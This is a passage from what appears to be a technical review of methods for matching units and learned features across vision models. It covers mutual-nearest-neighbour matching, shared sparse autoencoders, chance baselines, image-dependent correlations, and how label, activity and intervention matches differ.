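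The researchers measured a similar effect by reconstructing 5,000 ImageNet photographs with StyleGAN-XL. Adding the matches from all five networks improved PSNR, a measure of pixel accuracy, from 13.99 to 15.42. LPIPS, which measures how different two pictures look (lower is better), fell from 0.48 to 0.46. The researchers think the matches helped by constraining the picture's layout. Even mediocre pairs might do some of that, and the comparison doesn't include randomly paired units to test this.

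### Newer ways to align features

The 2023 method failed on diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise over many steps. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, used diffusion models that need only one step. They generated 50,000 pictures, ran them through three families of vision models, and kept pairs of units that were each other's best match. The number of matched units grew roughly as the total number of units raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, going from 40,000 units to 600,000 would multiply the matches by about five and cut their share of all units to about a third of what it was. Most units in a large model would therefore have no partner by this rule. One family, DINOv3, did not follow this growth pattern.

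Other researchers align learned features instead of the models' own units. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* learns a single set of 6,144 features shared by the final layers of DINOv2, SigLIP (which learned from images and text) and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet classes. Each training step converts one model's activations into these features, then uses them to approximate the activations of all three models.

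More than 1,000 features were active about equally often in each model. But a feature could be active on 100 image patches in each model without any patch in common, so the researchers also counted how often a feature was active in all three models at once. When a feature was active for DINOv2, it was active for all three models 27% of the time, compared with 33% for the vision transformer and 34% for SigLIP. These rates are far above the 0.01% expected if a feature were active on 1% of patches in each model independently, but most activations were still not shared by all three models.

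Joint training may also create some of the agreement, because it rewards features that help to reconstruct the activity of all three models. When the researchers trained a separate autoencoder on each model, only 23% to 38% of the shared features had a close counterpart among the features it learned. Randomly generated features had none. The researchers conclude that joint training finds concepts that separate training misses. However, two autoencoders trained separately on the same model might also overlap by well under 100%, so measuring that overlap would provide a useful comparison. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) objects that such methods align concepts only by their index in the feature list, while each model keeps its own version of the concept.

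Kondapaneni and colleagues test whether one model can predict another model's concepts. For each image class, they split the activity of a layer in the first model on image patches into ten concepts, each a pattern across many units. They then fit a weighted sum of the second model's units to the strength of each concept, and correlate the prediction with the true strength. In four pairs of models, including ResNet50 with a small vision transformer and DINO with MAE, the correlation was above 0.6 for most concepts. Each model predicted its own concepts considerably better. Some concepts that mattered to one model's decisions were poorly predicted by the other.

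Interpretable units seem more likely to have a counterpart in another network. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) scores how interpretable each unit's responses are and finds the unit's strongest correlation with any unit in another network. The score and the correlation were positively related in all twelve comparisons among four vision networks. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), models with more widely shared dimensions also better predicted activity in monkeys' visual cortex (r = 0.74) and human judgements of similarity (r = 0.76). These are correlations across models, so a third factor, such as the quality of the training data, could explain both the shared dimensions and the better predictions.

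### How many matches chance would produce

Searching many pairs always turns up some matches. The mutual nearest-neighbour rule sets no minimum correlation, and the most correlated pair overall passes it automatically. If two networks have $N_A$ and $N_B$ units and all the correlations are independent random numbers, the expected number of mutual best matches is

$$\frac{N_A N_B}{N_A + N_B - 1}$$

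For two networks of 40,000 units each, that is about 20,000 matches between units that have nothing to do with each other.

Dravid and colleagues measured the chance rate by shuffling the positions in one model's activations, so that each value lined up with the wrong part of the wrong image. Only about 20 to 100 matches remained. The formula overestimates the number of chance matches, probably because many units within a network resemble one another, so the same few units become the best match for thousands of others. The chance rate therefore has to be measured for each pair of networks. Untrained networks also gave very few matches, and larger ones did not consistently give more.

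Shuffling every position doesn't test whether units match only because the images share a layout. Generated objects tend to sit in the middle of the picture, so two units that respond to anything in the middle would correlate before the shuffle but not after it. Shuffling whole images while keeping each position in place would show how many matches come from layout alone.

Chance is less of a worry for a correlation as high as 0.5. If each of the 50,000 validation images that Li and colleagues used counts as one sample, the best match among 256 unrelated units would have a correlation of only about 0.015. But a correlation above chance does not show that two units detect the same concept, because units for sky and for clouds would also correlate. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) tests whether sparse features in two models are independent, and rejecting independence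 would not show that any two features are the same.

The studies ran quite different controls:

| Study | Control for chance | Other checks |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | None reported | Repeated the matching with mutual information, which kept seven of the eight best conv1 pairs |
| *Rosetta Neurons* | None reported | Reconstructed photographs with and without the matches |
| Kondapaneni and colleagues | A concept planted in only one of two models | Had each model predict its own concepts |
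| *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* | Randomly generated features | Compared shared features with separately trained ones |
| Dravid and colleagues | Untrained networks and shuffled positions | Compared real with generated images, and tried looser matching rules |

Kondapaneni and colleagues planted a pink square in bird pictures and trained two networks on them. For the first network, the square appeared on 70% of the images of one species, the common eider. For the second, it appeared on half of the images of every species, so it didn't help tell species apart. When the second network's activity was used to predict the first's pink-square concept, the similarity was about zero, while two other concepts still matched well. This is good evidence that the method can detect a real difference between networks.

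### Matches that depend on the images

Suppose one unit responds to stripes and another to the shape of a horse. If 10 of 100 images each show a zebra and the rest contain neither stripes nor horse shapes, the two units have a correlation of 1. Adding 10 images of striped shirts and 10 of brown horses reduces it to 0.4, although neither unit has changed. A high correlation therefore shows that two units respond alike to the images tested, but they may be responding to different cues that occur together in those images.

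Kondapaneni and colleagues found a concept in ResNet50 that responded to hands lifting barbells. The best prediction of its activity from the small vision transformer was too high for weight plates and gym equipment and too low for people. The concept and its prediction would look much the same on photographs of weightlifters.

Context can mislead both models in the same way. In one picture, units in StyleGAN-XL and DINO were both active where a dog's tongue would normally be, though no tongue was visible. The Rosetta researchers give this as an example of a possibly spurious correlation. The units agree with each other, so the match may be sound and only the label "tongue" wrong.

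Using a generator's pictures further limits the comparison to concepts the generator can draw. A generator trained on cats will not draw a bus, so the method can't find shared bus units. Dravid and colleagues tested the effect of using generated pictures with two models that accept any image, OpenCLIP and DINOv2. Generated pictures gave about 93% as many matches as photographs, and the two sets of matched pairs had an IoU of about 0.8. Together, these figures imply that about 86% of the matches found with photographs reappeared with generated pictures. This is reassuring for a generator that covers all of ImageNet's classes, but it doesn't extend to one that draws only cats.

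The method also can't compare two generators directly, because it can't make them draw the same picture. Even the five other networks in the 2023 study are linked only through the generator. If units B and C each correlate with generator unit A on the same pictures, their correlation with each other is at least

$$r_{AB}\,r_{AC} - \sqrt{(1-r_{AB}^2)(1-r_{AC}^2)}$$

If both correlations are 0.9, B and C must have a correlation of at least 0.62. If both are 0.7, the minimum is slightly below zero, so B and C could be uncorrelated.

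### What each kind of match establishes

| Match | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Each unit fits the same concept better than any other on the list | Whether the two units are ever active in the same places |
| Activity | The units respond alike to the images shown | Which cue each unit uses, and what its network does with the result |
| Intervention | One model's signal can replace the other's without changing a given output | Whether this holds for other outputs and other images |

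Two units can share a label even if their activations don't overlap, and two nearly identical units can get different labels when the top two concepts have similar scores.

Removing a "tree" unit from each of two networks doesn't establish that the units match under intervention, because the effects may not be comparable. Kondapaneni and colleagues come closer with what they call a replacement test. They replace the strength of one concept in the first model with the strength predicted from the second model, then run the rest of the first model to get its classification. They compare the result with what happens when the replacement is predicted from the first model's own activity. Worse matches changed the output more for concepts that mattered to the decision, but even a poor match made no difference for unimportant concepts. A replacement that leaves the output unchanged is therefore informative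 about similarity only if the concept matters to the decision.

Interventions can also make two networks seem more similar than they are. In a technique called stitching, researchers join the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another with a trained layer in between. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) warns that if this layer is trained only to get the right output, it can exploit irregularities in how the models make decisions. The joined network may then work well even though its two halves represent images differently.

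### Label and activity on the same units

No published study seems to have measured both label agreement and activity agreement for the same pairs of units across two vision models. The closest result compares units within one network. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.44 between the similarity of two units' labels and the similarity of their ten most activating images, using 500 random pairs of units from the final layer of a ResNet-50. Random pairs rarely include two units that respond to the same thing, so this correlation is weak evidence about units with matching labels. It is also based only on each unit's top ten images.

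Dravid and colleagues already have most of what such a study needs. They showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each unit in hundreds of matched pairs. It judged the two units in a pair separately and wrote a short description of each. They report how many units seemed to respond to a single feature, but not how often the two descriptions in a pair agreed.

One could use Network Dissection to label both units in each matched pair, with the same images and vocabulary, and count how often the labels agree. The chance rate is how often randomly paired units would agree, which depends on how common each label is. For example, *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* assigns "dog" to more than 146 of the 2,048 units in one ResNet50 layer. If another network had the same proportion of "dog" units, a random pair would share that label about 0.5% of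 the time. Summing this probability over all labels gives the chance rate. Agreement well above that rate would show that labels follow the units' activity across models.
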